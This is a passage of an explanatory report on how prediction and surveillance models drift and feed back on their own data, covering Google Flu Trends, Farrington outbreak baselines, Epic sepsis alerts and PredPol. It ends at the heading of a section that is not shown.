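American flu surveillance gets its ground truth every week, whereas at Aalborg someone had to draw boxes by hand to find out how many people a detector had missed. Nearly 3,000 healthcare providers tell the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) how many patients they saw and how many had a flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. CDC publishes the percentage with flu-like illness one to two weeks later. From 2008 to 2015, Google Flu Trends published an estimate of that percentage within about a day, using only Google searches. Its estimates drifted badly, and because both series were public, outsiders could work out when and by how much.

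### How 50 million queries became 45

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe the original model. The team, from Google and CDC, took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and counted each one week by week from 2003, as a share of all searches in the same place. The model itself was small:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(Q) + ε

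Here P is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that belong to a chosen set of queries, and logit(P) is ln(P / (1 − P)). The two β values come from fitting the formula to past data, and ε is the remaining error.

A program chose the queries. It fitted the formula to each query separately in each of nine regions, which took 450 million fits, and ranked the queries by how well their estimates matched CDC's figures in weeks held back from the fitting. It then added the top queries together and found that the match was best with 45 of them. All 45 concerned flu, related illnesses, remedies or complications. Queries about high school basketball, which is played in winter, ranked lower, as did "oscar nominations", at number 81. According to Ginsberg and colleagues, the basketball queries ranked too low to be included, though critics later wrote that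 the engineers had removed them by hand.

The estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures over 42 further weeks that the program had not used. The team presented the tool as a supplement to ordinary surveillance and warned that frightened healthy people might also search for flu and inflate the estimates.

### The missed wave of spring 2009

The first serious failure was an underestimate. A new flu virus, H1N1, reached the United States in spring 2009, and Google's estimates hardly moved. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) measured how far Google's estimates and the official counts each rose above their normal levels for the time of year. By that measure, the model picked up about 3% of the national wave.

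Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) examined the search queries to find the reason in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, another paper from Google and CDC. Searches about complications such as pneumonia made up 42% of the original model's search volume, and during the pandemic people made fewer of them than expected from the official figures. Searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the disease. The virus also arrived in warm weather, when sick people may use different search terms.

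Google launched a new model that September, trained on data that included the first wave. It used about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the old set, and searches for flu symptoms made up 69% of the volume, up from 8%. For the first wave, the new model's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the official figures, compared with 0.29 for the old model's. The second wave is a fairer test because most of it came after the launch, too late to be in the training data. The old model's correlation was also high for that wave, at 0.92, but its typical error was 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the new model.

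### A hundred weeks too high

In February 2013 *Nature* reported that Google was estimating more than double the official share of visits. Olson and colleagues give peaks of 10.6% for Google and 6.1% for CDC, which is less than double, but Google's peak came three weeks after CDC's. The official figure had already begun to fall by then, so the gap within a single week could be wider. The model also put the start of the season eight weeks too early. The weekly estimates still accounted for 90% of the variation in the official figures (R² = 0.90) because they rose and fell at roughly the right times, so an operator who monitored only the correlation would have seen little wrong.

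The overestimates had started long before that winter. From 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013, Google's figure was too high in 100 of 108 weeks. (Those dates cover 107 weekly figures, so the published count may be off by one.)

A health official can live with an estimate of 2.4% when the truth is 2.0%, and would not investigate one such week. But the errors of a sound model should fall on both sides of the truth. Fitting a formula of this kind leaves errors that average zero over the training data, on the logit scale, so a roughly even split is a reasonable baseline. If each week's error were equally likely to be high or low, and independent of the others, the chance of at least 100 high weeks would be

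Σ C(108, k) / 2¹⁰⁸, summed over k = 0 to 8, ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻²¹

where C(108, k) is the number of ways to pick the k weeks that are not high. That is about one in 850 billion billion.

The weekly errors were not independent, however, so the real evidence is much weaker. A flu season lasts for months, and whatever makes people search more this week will probably do so next week too. Google's error in one week helped predict its error in the next, and the size and direction of the errors varied with the season. If the sign of the error could change only every four weeks, the record would amount to 27 independent draws, 25 of them high. The chance of getting at least that many is about one in 350,000. With twelve-week blocks there would be nine draws, and at least eight would be high about one time in 50. If each winter had a single cause that set the sign for the whole year, the chance of two high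 years in a row would be one in four.

The run of errors in one direction still points to drift, because the model had no such bias in the period it was fitted to. Dependence between the errors is hardly an excuse for them, since anyone who can predict an error can subtract it. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart would have added up the weekly errors.

### Old counts against fresh searches

Flu rises every winter, so even a crude model can correlate highly with the official counts. Beating a simple forecast is a harder test. A forecast based on the time of year and official counts that were a couple of weeks old had an average error of 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Even official counts three weeks old predicted the current flu level better than Google's up-to-date estimate did.

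A model that combined the old counts, Google's estimate and Google's recent errors had the lowest average error, 0.232. This was about a quarter less than the error of the forecast from old counts alone and half that of Google's estimate alone. The searches still contained information that the official counts lacked, even after the level of Google's estimates had drifted.

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to Google because they used the final official figures. Providers report late, so CDC revises its numbers for weeks. For example, one release of CDC's *Percentage of Visits for Influenza-Like-Illness Reported by ILINet 2025-2026 Season* gives 68,779 flu-like visits for week 48 of 2025, which CDC later raised to 70,093. Officials in mid-season have only the provisional figures, so Kandula and Shaman built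 their forecast from those. They also corrected Google's estimate with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and refitted it every week to the latest official counts. The table gives the mean squared error for the week that CDC had not yet reported.

| Season | Forecast from provisional counts | Google alone | Google, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 0.317 | 0.546 | 0.214 |
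| 2011–12 | 0.187 | 0.355 | 0.152 |
| 2012–13 | 0.431 | 5.753 | 0.617 |
| 2013–14 | 0.273 | 0.290 | 0.221 |
| 2014–15 | 0.420 | 0.342 | 0.268 |

The correction cut Google's error by 89% in 2012–13 and by 44% outside that season. Kandula and Shaman take the 89% cut as evidence that a routine correction could have prevented the extreme failure that winter. Their figures also show that the forecast made without Google was more accurate than the corrected estimate in 2012–13, but less accurate in each of the other four seasons.

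Google also revised the American model in August 2013 and August 2014, so the better scores at the bottom of the table come from newer versions. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google would update the model annually, but Kandula and Shaman list no updates between the 2009 and 2013 revisions. Google stopped publishing estimates in August 2015 without giving a reason.

### Why the estimates drifted

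One explanation is that Google changed its search engine. In June 2011 the company reported that it now suggested additional search terms alongside its results, and in February 2012 it reported that it now listed possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms such as a cough. Someone with a cold might then click through to searches about flu, and the model would count those searches as a sign of flu. Lazer (2014), in *Mistaken Analysis*, blames the assumption that the relation between searches and flu would stay constant while the technology changed. In this report's terms, this is concept drift, because the same share of searches now indicated less flu.

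The dates fit, and searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with the model's errors, but this evidence is circumstantial. Google never published the full list of queries, and it made 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012 alone, so outsiders cannot tie the errors to any one change. A stronger test would compare how often people searched for flu with the new suggestions switched on and off.

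People's search behaviour may also have changed for reasons unrelated to Google's software. This explanation has good support for 2009, when Cook and colleagues found that searches for flu complications were lower than expected. For 2012–13, the usual explanation is alarming press coverage, which may well have raised the peak but canneasily explain overestimates that began in August 2011. Defenders of the search-engine explanation add that the 2009 model performed well during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu scare of 2009. That argument is weaker than it seems, because the model's training data included both scares.

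The program originally selected its queries by comparing 50 million candidates with 1,152 data points (128 weeks in each of nine regions). Flu tends to rise in all the regions at about the same time, and with so many candidates, some will match by chance. The 45 selected queries were at least about illness, but people search for bronchitis and pneumonia every winter, whether or not there is much flu. The held-back weeks could not reveal this problem because they contained another ordinary winter. In spring 2009, the model failed the first real test of whether it was detecting flu or winter.

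Chance matches poorly explain the errors from 2011 to 2013. Queries that had matched flu by accident should go wrong in different directions, but the estimates stayed too high for two years. Changes to the search engine are the most likely main cause, though nobody outside Google has been able to prove it. For the 2009 errors, the evidence supports a mixture of queries tied to the season and changes in people's behaviour.

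The official figure is also an imperfect standard. It counts visits to a doctor, and Cook and colleagues note that in the first weeks of the pandemic people went to the doctor with milder symptoms than usual. A change like that can shift the official figure and open a gap between it and Google's estimate.

### Keeping old outbreaks out of the baseline

Google included the first pandemic wave in its training data so that the next model would recognise a similar wave. A health agency that looks for unusual numbers of cases, by contrast, needs a baseline of case counts without an outbreak. If an old outbreak stays in the baseline, it raises the threshold and can hide the next outbreak.

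Suppose an agency counts cases of a rare salmonella strain. For this week in each of the past five years, it recorded 6, 14, 8, 40 and 12 cases, and the 40 came from a contaminated batch of food. This year it has recorded 30. The agency sets its threshold at the mean plus two standard deviations.

| How the year with 40 cases counts | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full | 16.0 | 13.8 | 44 |
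| Reweighted once | 12.3 | 9.5 | 31 |
| Reweighted twice | 10.9 | 6.6 | 24 |
| Not at all | 10.0 | 3.7 | 17 |

With the old outbreak counted in full, this year's 30 cases raise no alarm, although they are three times the normal number. The middle rows use a simplified version of the Farrington method, which the statistician Paddy Farrington and colleagues published in 1996. The old outbreak's 40 cases lie 1.74 standard deviations above the mean. The method divides the weight of a value that high by the square of its distance from the mean, which is about three here, then recalculates everything and repeats. After two rounds, the threshold is low enough for this year's 30 cases to raise an alarm.

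The full method works as follows, according to Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues, in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*:

1. Take the counts for the current week of the year, and for three weeks on either side, from each of the past five years. This gives 35 counts.
2. Fit a curve to them, with a long-term trend if the data support one, and allow the counts to vary more than pure chance would make them.
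3. Reduce the weight of any count more than one standardised unit above the curve, and fit again until the result settles.
4. Calculate the expected count μ for this week, and a threshold U that an outbreak-free week should exceed only about 0.5% of the time.
5. Compute the exceedance score, (y − μ) / (U − μ), where y is this week's count. A score of 1 or more flags the disease, and epidemiologists look at the highest scores first.

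England and Wales used this method from the early 1990s, eventually on more than 3,300 organisms a week. It needs no tuning for each disease, which *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014) gives as the main reason for its popularity. But Noufaily, Enki and colleagues found in *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems* (2012) that it raised too many false alarms. One cause was the cut-off in step 3. If counts follow a bell curve, about 16% of ordinary weeks lie more than one standard deviation above the mean. Giving those weeks less weight makes past counts look lower and steadier than they were, so the threshold ends up too low.

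The revision, published in full in 2013 and often called the flexible Farrington method, raises the cut-off to 2.58, which only about 0.5% of ordinary weeks would exceed. No value in the salmonella example could exceed that cut-off, because the bad year inflates the standard deviation used to judge it, and none of five values can lie more than 1.79 standard deviations above their mean. The revised method therefore also uses data from the whole year instead of a seven-week window, and adjusts for season with a ten-level factor. A few outbreak weeks then stand out against some 200 ordinary ones. Going back further than five years would add more data, but *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* advises against it because reporting practices change.

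Including the most recent weeks in a baseline can make a detector miss outbreaks. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* gives the example of a simple detector that uses the previous seven weeks as its baseline. It caught a 2011 salmonella outbreak in Germany that came from sprouts, but the outbreak then entered the baseline and raised the threshold so much that a smaller one would have gone unnoticed. The software's version of the revised Farrington method leaves the last 26 weeks out of the baseline by default.

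Enki and colleagues tested the revision on weekly counts for 2,304 organisms. They split each real series into background and outbreaks, moved the outbreaks forward by a year and recombined the two, so that they knew where every outbreak was. The false positive rate fell from 1.63% to 0.87%, or from about 33 false alarms a week to 17 for every 2,000 organisms. But the share of outbreaks detected also fell, from 57% to 51%, and among outbreaks of eleven weeks or more that both versions caught, the average delay rose from 1.3 weeks to more than 2.4. Public Health England, the national agency at the time, accepted this trade-off and adopted the revision.

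### Baselines in use in 2025 and 2026

Its successor, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), still runs the revised method every week on five years of data, according to *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025). COVID-19 had no five-year history, so in 2020 UKHSA's predecessor built a daily version for 316 local areas, with a 42-day baseline ending about two weeks before the present. An area turned red if its cases exceeded the threshold on two of the last 14 days, or if they were above the expected number on 12 of those days, however small the excess. The second condition detects errors that are mostly in the same direction. If cases were equally likely to be above or below the expected number each day, independently of other days, an area would meet this condition 0.65% of the time, which amounts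 to about two areas on any given day. In practice, it probably happened more often.

The data used by the COVID-19 version changed in March 2021, when schools began testing pupils regularly. The model adjusted for the number of tests, so the many new results, mostly negative, made the infection rate appear to fall. When testing dropped again, the rate appeared to jump and more areas turned red. The team removed the adjustment and relied on case numbers alone.

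*Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* found that, on daily data, the RAMMIE method typically raised the alarm two to three days earlier than the flexible Farrington method, but raised alarms less consistently once an outbreak was under way.

Agencies also publish much simpler comparisons. Healthcare Management's *UKHSA reports 18% rise in norovirus* (2026) puts laboratory reports for two weeks in January at 73.8% above the five-season average. Past outbreaks inflate a plain average like this. One season at three times the usual level raises a five-season average by 40%, which makes a later season look milder than it is.

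In the United States, the National Adult and Influenza Immunization Summit (2026) reports that the share of visits for flu-like illness stayed above the national baseline of 3.1% for 15 consecutive weeks in the 2025–26 season. CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* describes a threshold for changes in the share of flu tests that come back positive, based only on quiet periods, when fewer than 2% of tests are positive. The threshold is the average change in those periods (0.16 percentage points) plus two standard deviations (0.37), rounded to 0.5. This keeps epidemics out of the baseline, but positivity may swing more during an epidemic than in the quiet periods used to set the threshold.

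## Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals when the patients changed

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Quick treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell at the time whether a patient has sepsis, and even afterwards, which patients had it depends on which common definition is used. A hospital therefore has nothing like CDC's weekly flu figures to check its alarms against.

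The Epic Sepsis Model is part of the patient-record software that Epic Systems sells to American hospitals. The original version is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of a patient's data into a probability. The data include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication. Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, meant as the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. The University of Michigan's hospital sent an alert at a score of 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6, according to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Even with perfect calibration, 94 of every 100 patients who score exactly 6 would not develop sepsis within six hours.

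### More alerts from fewer patients

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case, used an alert threshold of 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Start of week, in days from first case | Inpatients | Alerts per day | Alerts per 100 inpatients |
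|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4 |
| −14 | 10,001 | 956 | 9.6 |
| −7 | 10,189 | 894 | 8.8 |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4 |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6 |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2 |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5 |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8 |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0 |

The study mainly compares the week starting on day −21 with the week starting on day 21. Daily alerts rose 43% while the number of inpatients fell 35%, so alerts per inpatient rose by a factor of 2.2 (1.43 / 0.65). The paper's rounded shares for the two weeks, 9% and 21%, give a factor of 2.3, but the unrounded figures agree with 2.2.

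Nurses at the University of Michigan noticed the problem. They reported more alerts than they could cope with, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

A control chart might have given an earlier warning, depending on what it tracked. In the eight weeks before the first case, the 24 hospitals averaged 921 alerts a day, with a standard deviation of 42 between weeks. A three-sigma chart would have had an upper limit of 1,047, which the count first exceeded in the week starting on day 21. Alerts per 100 inpatients averaged 9.0, with a standard deviation of 0.43, and passed their limit of 10.3 two weeks earlier. The raw count had stayed flat because the wards were emptying while each remaining patient became more likely to set off an alert. Eight weeks is a short baseline, though, and the counts at a single hospital fluctuate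 more than the total for 24.

### Sicker patients or a worse model

Alert volume is easy to monitor because the software already produces it and no one has to make a diagnosis, but it doesn't show why the volume changed. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many fairly healthy patients from the wards. If the 3,525 patients missing by day 21 would never have set off an alert, and nothing else had changed, the same 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, or 14.4 per 100. Cancelled operations can therefore explain a rise from 9.4 to at most 14.4 alerts per 100 patients, but not the further rise to 20.5.

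The rest could have come from sicker patients. More than a quarter of people hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. COVID-19 could also have raised scores in patients without sepsis, so that a score of 6 indicated sepsis less often than before, which would be concept drift. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their data cannot separate these explanations. They add that even correct alerts may have been of limited use, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis response around bacterial infections.

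Some indirect evidence suggests that sicker patients make the model less accurate. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals from 2020 to 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. But the study compared different hospitals, so its findings may not apply to a single hospital whose patients change.

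To separate a change in patients from a change in accuracy, a hospital would need more than the scores, model versions, thresholds and staff decisions that belong in any baseline log. It would also need:

- the vital signs and laboratory results behind each score, including which were missing
- the reason for admission, the ward and any COVID-19 test result
- the times of cultures, antibiotics and other treatment
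- a later diagnosis by someone who has not seen the score, for a random sample of patients with and without alerts.

An analyst who knows each patient's reason for admission and test result can compare alert rates among similar patients. Suppose a group of hospitals had 4,000 elective patients before the pandemic, 3% of whom set off an alert on a given day, and 6,000 emergency patients, 14% of whom did. That makes 960 alerts from 10,000 patients. Afterwards, the hospitals have 500 elective patients, 4,100 emergency patients without COVID-19 and 2,000 patients with it. If the first two groups still set off alerts at 3% and 14%, and 39% of the COVID-19 patients do, the total is 1,369 alerts from 6,600 patients, close to the real figures for day 21. In this invented case, the whole increase comes from the change in the mix of patients.

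It is still unclear whether 39% is too high. The hospitals have no earlier COVID-19 patients to compare with, so judging the figure requires knowing how many of these patients had sepsis. If most did, the alerts reflected real illness, but if few did, the model was unsuited to the new disease even though its software had not changed.

### A steady rate of missed cases

In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, alerts stayed between 8.5 and 9.6 per 100 inpatients. An operator might well have chosen those weeks as a fixed baseline, although researchers at the University of Michigan found that the model performed badly in 38,455 hospitalisations there between December 2018 and October 2019, just before the 24-hospital count began.

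Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 (67%) of them. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis, so staff had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A chart based on the quiet weeks could have detected a change from this performance, but it would also have shown a return to it as a recovery.

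The researchers also measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They found 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team instead used a clinical definition and discarded scores that came after treatment had begun.

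Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, but later evaluations also found weak performance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 across 922,754 patients, with very large differences between sites.

### The second version of the model

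Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Hospitals can train it on their own records. By August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals on version 2, and more than 100 organisations still on version 1.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a sepsis model on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. Version 2 sent the alerts while version 1 ran silently, so both scored the same patients. The AUROC ranged across sites from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 and from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients version 2 flagged had sepsis, about twice the share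 for version 1.

That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that uses another's threshold may therefore get very different alerts, and a hospital that upgrades from version 1 needs a new baseline for its alert volume.

The study's definition of sepsis required a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alert led a doctor to order them for a patient with failing organs, those orders could help the patient meet the definition, and the alert would then count as correct. Only version 2 sent alerts, so this would have favoured it. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

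In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They ran a locally trained version 2 at Mass General Brigham from March to August 2024, recomputed its accuracy every week and found no drift. For the same 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. A hospital that changed definitions partway through monitoring could therefore see the AUROC jump by 0.09 with no change in the model or the patients.

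How analysts count predictions can matter even more. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, using a version 2 without local training. When they took only the highest score from each hospitalisation, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they tested every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse experiences. Muting the alarm for eight hours after each alert, a common remedy for alert fatigue, reduced the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later, correct ones.

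### Calibration that drifts slowly

COVID-19 changed the mix of patients on the wards within a month. Clinical models also lose accuracy over years, as treatments improve and the patients change. Calibration often worsens before the ranking of patients does. If every patient's risk halves, the sickest still score highest and the AUROC barely changes, but the stated probabilities are twice what they should be.

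*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* shows that a model's calibration can worsen much faster than its discrimination. The model predicts which children in an emergency department will be admitted to hospital. Without retraining, its AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while a measure of its calibration error almost quadrupled, from 2.73 to 10.6. By 2024 it increasingly underestimated the chance of admission for high-risk children.

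*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* found the opposite error in other models, which increasingly overestimated risk as the predicted events became rarer. For acute kidney injury, the models' performance diverged when the relationships between the inputs and the outcome changed. In that study, regression models needed more frequent checks and updates than machine-learning models.

Many hospitals update on a fixed schedule, which wastes effort when nothing has changed and comes too late when something has. Sharon Davis, Michael Matheny and colleagues devised an alternative that compares predictions with outcomes as the outcomes arrive, as Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) describes. It maintains a calibration curve, which gives the observed frequency of the event for each predicted probability, and adjusts the curve slightly after each patient. A simple version of such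 a curve is

logit(q) = a + b · logit(p)

where p is the model's prediction, q is the frequency estimated from recent outcomes, and logit is the same function as in Google's flu model. With perfect calibration, a is 0 and b is 1. Suppose the model gives a patient a 20% risk and the event does not happen. The outcome, counted as 0, is 0.2 below the prediction, so with a step size of 0.05 the program lowers a by 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01, and also adjusts b slightly. One patient hardly matters. But if the odds of the event halve for everyone, a gradually settles near −0.69, the logarithm of one half, and the curve shows that patients with a predicted risk of 20% have a real risk of about 11%.

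The system tracks recent gaps between prediction and curve in an adaptive-length window and raises an alarm when the newer gaps are clearly larger than the older ones. It then offers the recent data for updating the model. In simulations, most of those data came from after the drift had begun, so a hospital would not be retraining mainly on outdated cases. However, the method depends on recorded outcomes, which change when a sepsis alert succeeds.

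### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors see the warning, give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure holds. The record then shows a high predicted risk and no event, as it would for a false alarm. Here the prediction helps to prevent the event itself, whereas in predictive policing it affects which crimes the police observe and record.

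Suppose a model correctly assigns a 30% risk of septic shock to 1,000 of 10,000 patients, whom it flags, and a 1% risk to the other 9,000. Because of the alerts, doctors treat 80% of the flagged patients, chosen without regard to who would have gone into shock, and treatment prevents half of the cases that would have occurred among those treated. Without treatment, 300 flagged patients would be expected to go into shock. Doctors treat 240 of them and prevent shock in 120.

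| | Without the extra treatment | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Shock among 1,000 flagged patients | 300 | 180 |
| Shock among 9,000 other patients | 90 | 90 |
| Share of flagged patients who go into shock | 30% | 18% |
| Share of all shock cases flagged | 77% | 67% |

The model has not changed, but both measures of its accuracy have fallen. A calibration monitor would correctly show that patients with a predicted risk of 30% now go into shock only 18% of the time. If the hospital retrains the model on these records without information about the treatment, the new model learns to give such patients a risk of 18%. With an alert threshold of 20%, they no longer trigger an alert. If doctors then stop giving the extra treatment, the 120 prevented cases return. The next retraining raises the predicted risk back to 30%, the alerts resume, and the cycle can repeat.

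Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated this problem with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked, and set each model to catch 90% of cases. After a single retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged). A new mortality model trained after a kidney-injury model had been in use lost 8% to 15%. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, because treatment prompted by one changed the outcomes the other was predicting.

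The ranges are wide because they depend on assumptions about clinicians and treatments, and a hospital rarely knows in advance which assumptions will hold. No updating method worked in every simulated case. Retraining is not always harmful, though. In the paediatric study, weekly retraining kept the AUROC at 0.838 in 2024 and reduced the calibration error to 1.78. But that study simulated retraining on past records, and predicting a child's admission does not usually lead to treatment that prevents it.

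A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that estimates a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients with lung failure, in a hospital that reserves its artificial-lung machines for patients with at least a 10% chance. Those patients go without the machine and die, and the retrained model lowers its estimate to zero. Its accuracy looks excellent throughout. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* concludes that a model that ranks patients less well after deployment may be doing good. Once doctors act on a model's predictions, a hospital therefore cannot judge the model by its recorded accuracy alone.

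### Estimating what would have happened

A hospital could get a clean comparison by withholding the alerts from a random group of patients and measuring accuracy there, but this becomes hard to justify once staff rely on the alerts. Adding treatment to the model's inputs also has a drawback. Sicker patients tend to receive more treatment, so the model may associate treatment with danger and raise its risk estimates for patients whom the treatment has protected.

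Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose correcting the recorded figures instead. For the share of alerts that were right, the formula is

corrected share = P(D|A) − CE / P(A)

where P(D|A) is the recorded share of flagged patients who have the event, P(A) is the share of all patients flagged, and CE is the change in the overall event rate that the model caused. In the septic shock example, the alerts prevented 120 cases among 10,000 patients, so CE is −0.012. The corrected share is 0.18 + 0.012 / 0.1 = 0.30, the true value.

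CE is hard to measure because nobody can observe the 120 cases that never happened. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the effect of the treatment and from how many patients received it before and after the model was introduced. This requires records of every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and no test can show that the list is complete. In their simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true values, while the uncorrected share of correct alerts was off by about 65% once the model had raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points. The method handles only one prediction per patient, so it does not yet work for a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

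Hospitals need to know which patients' care the model influenced, both for the correction and for any later retraining. Vaid recommends that health systems start tracking those patients promptly, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the study's advice to simulate the updating strategy at each hospital before using it.

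A simpler check is to track the event rate among patients without an alert. If the model influences doctors only through its alerts, this distortion doesn't affect that rate, which stays at 1% in the example however well the treatment works. If the rate rose to 2%, either the model would be missing more cases or the unflagged patients would have become sicker, and the hospital would need the admission records to find out which.

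## Predictive policing that learns from its own patrols

Place-based prediction software uses a police force's crime records to choose where patrols should go, and what the patrols find can enter the records used for the next prediction. Like sepsis alerts, patrols may prevent the predicted event, but they also add to the records because officers notice offences that nobody would have reported. The force learns much less about streets its officers did not visit than a hospital learns about patients who set off no sepsis alert, because those patients are still on the ward.

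The best-known program of this kind was PredPol, later renamed Geolitica. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the algorithm behind it, which borrows from models of earthquake aftershocks. It divides a city into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and estimates a crime rate for each box n at time t:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω · e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

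Here μₙ is the box's long-term background rate, and the sum runs over the crimes recorded there at earlier times tᵢ. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the estimate. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω determines how quickly the effect fades. Every day at 4 a.m. the program refits the formula to the last 365 days of records and maps the 20 highest-ranked boxes for each shift. Its baseline is therefore a moving one-year window, and its only information about a box is the crime that somebody recorded there.

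### Drug arrests and drug use in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland police records of drug crime. To get ground truth that did not come from the police, they built a synthetic population with the same make-up as Oakland's and estimated its drug use from a 2011 national health survey.

On the maps, estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, varying mainly with population, while drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Survey estimates of this kind can easily be wrong by a factor of two, but an error large enough to explain this gap is very unlikely.

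Lum and Isaac then used the algorithm to predict drug crime for every day of 2011. It mostly flagged places that were already over-represented in the arrest records. Police following its predictions would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although drug use was roughly equal in both groups according to the survey. PredPol has replied to such criticism that its algorithm uses no data on race (The Markup, 2021). That is true, but in a segregated city the location of past arrests carries much of the same information.

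So far the simulation had no feedback, because the patrols did not change the records. In a second run, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent extra police, and gave the algorithm the enlarged records the next day. The predicted crime rate in the targeted squares, relative to the rate elsewhere, climbed further above its level in the first run.

Oakland police had not used these predictions to direct patrols, and the 20% was an assumption. The survey estimates also locate drug users at their homes, although they may buy or carry drugs elsewhere. HRDAG, Lum's research group, responds in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, for which the home address is a reasonable guide. The group adds that the feedback would appear even if the original records were perfectly representative, which is right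 provided that extra patrols find extra crime.

### An urn with two colours of ball

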